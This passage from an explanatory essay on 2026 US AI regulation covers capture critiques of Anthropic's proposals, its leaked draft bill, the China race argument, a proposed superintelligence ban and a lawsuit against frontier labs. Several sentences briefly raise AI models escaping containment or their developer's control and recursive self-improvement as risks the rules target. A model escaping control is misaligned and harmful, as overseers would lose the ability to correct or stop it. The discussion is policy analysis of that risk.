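Sacks called the November proposal obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post in the conservative National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

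Sacks's example is weak because a law limited to companies at or near the frontier would not cover most businesses with small custom models. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. His objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the law to smaller models.

His case is stronger for a challenger approaching the frontier. Suppose that assessments, tests and evaluators cost any covered company $100 million a year. That would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company taking in $50 billion and 20 percent for one taking in $500 million. Congress could reduce the difference by funding the tests with fees based on revenue.

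The speed limit might help rivals catch up if it followed Anthropic's version and applied only to models that advance the frontier, because the leading company would have to wait. If it instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait, including a challenger that was still behind. The pacing rule seems more likely to protect the leaders, since an agency could stop a newcomer from training a model for lacking the large safety and security teams that Anthropic and OpenAI already have.

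Writers who want strong regulation have also objected to Anthropic helping to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticises Trump for resisting regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Neither objection depends on Amodei being insincere, since a company can fear a technology and still prefer the rules that suit it best.

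### Anthropic's draft bill and the campaign money

Capture can also mean persuading lawmakers to pass weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill also differed from Amodei's November essay on most of the points that matter for stopping a model.

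| | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| How the government blocks a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | A defined administrative process |
| When it can do so | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | When a model's abilities exceed its safeguards |
| Who evaluates models | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A government agency or licensed private testers |
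| State frontier AI laws | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, is the source for the risk threshold. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it even harder for a court to stop a frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors without licences or standards would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

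The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praises its rules on company security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. After the June export order, Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft went well beyond requiring officials to show their evidence, and it gave Commerce no power to set standards later.

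Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's June framework as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Cimino also said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz thinks this misses the point, because circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the text and that his team had exceeded its task.

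Cimino's account explains why the draft omitted the speed limit but not why it included self-certified evaluators, since Amodei had proposed in his June essay that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators. The November essay corrects this and several of the draft's other weaknesses, but it is an outline, and Congress would need legislative text to pass.

The leaked draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress than its lobbying reports, which list its spending and the bills it discussed but not the changes it asked for. Campaign donations are a little more informative. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, which fits its public position. Greg Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits, but he and his wife have been among the largest donors to Leading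 the Future, a rival group that Andreessen Horowitz also funds. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Leading the Future campaigns for a single national policy in place of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, which sets some limits.

### What the China argument assumes

Johnson and Trump argue that slowing American companies would let China win. Amodei uses the same argument against a pause but not against a 90-day wait, so he disagrees with them partly about how much delay would let China win.

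Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep working and older models would keep running during each wait. But the United States could plausibly lose its lead over a long series of waits, and supporters of the speed limit should acknowledge that risk.

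Lifland and colleagues dispute another of the argument's assumptions, that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese companies distil American models and could steal American methods and weights, so if American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. This would slow China most while it was behind, and not at all once it had caught up. Better security at American companies would also slow copying, without delaying their own research.

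Restricting chip exports is another way to keep the lead. Amodei supports stricter export controls, including the three measures that lawmakers attached to the December defence bill. A country that limits its rival's computing can spend more time on safety without losing its lead, if the restrictions work. The smuggling of Nvidia chips gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Finally, the argument depends on the leading country being able to control what it builds. If a model escaped its developer, it would matter much less whether the developer was American or Chinese. China's government presumably does not want to lose control of AI either, and the two countries agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to slow down would go much further, and each side would need some way to verify it.

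### A proposed ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further than Amodei does. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise some existing AI.

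Amodei's plan would let a company train a more capable model once it had adequate safeguards, whereas the ban would forbid superintelligence regardless of safeguards. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That narrower ban is closer to the speed limit, which Amodei also intends to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The main difference is that Amodei would let a new model help build its successor after the wait.

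On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

California judges can order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the nonprofits could win such an order without a new statute. But private plaintiffs must usually show that the practice cost them money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. A judge might also hesitate to halt an industry under a law about business conduct while Congress was considering bills on the subject.

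The suit gives executives a legal reason to say less about the dangers of their products. It does not seem to have deterred them so far, since Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all called for limits on AI 18 days after the nonprofits filed it.
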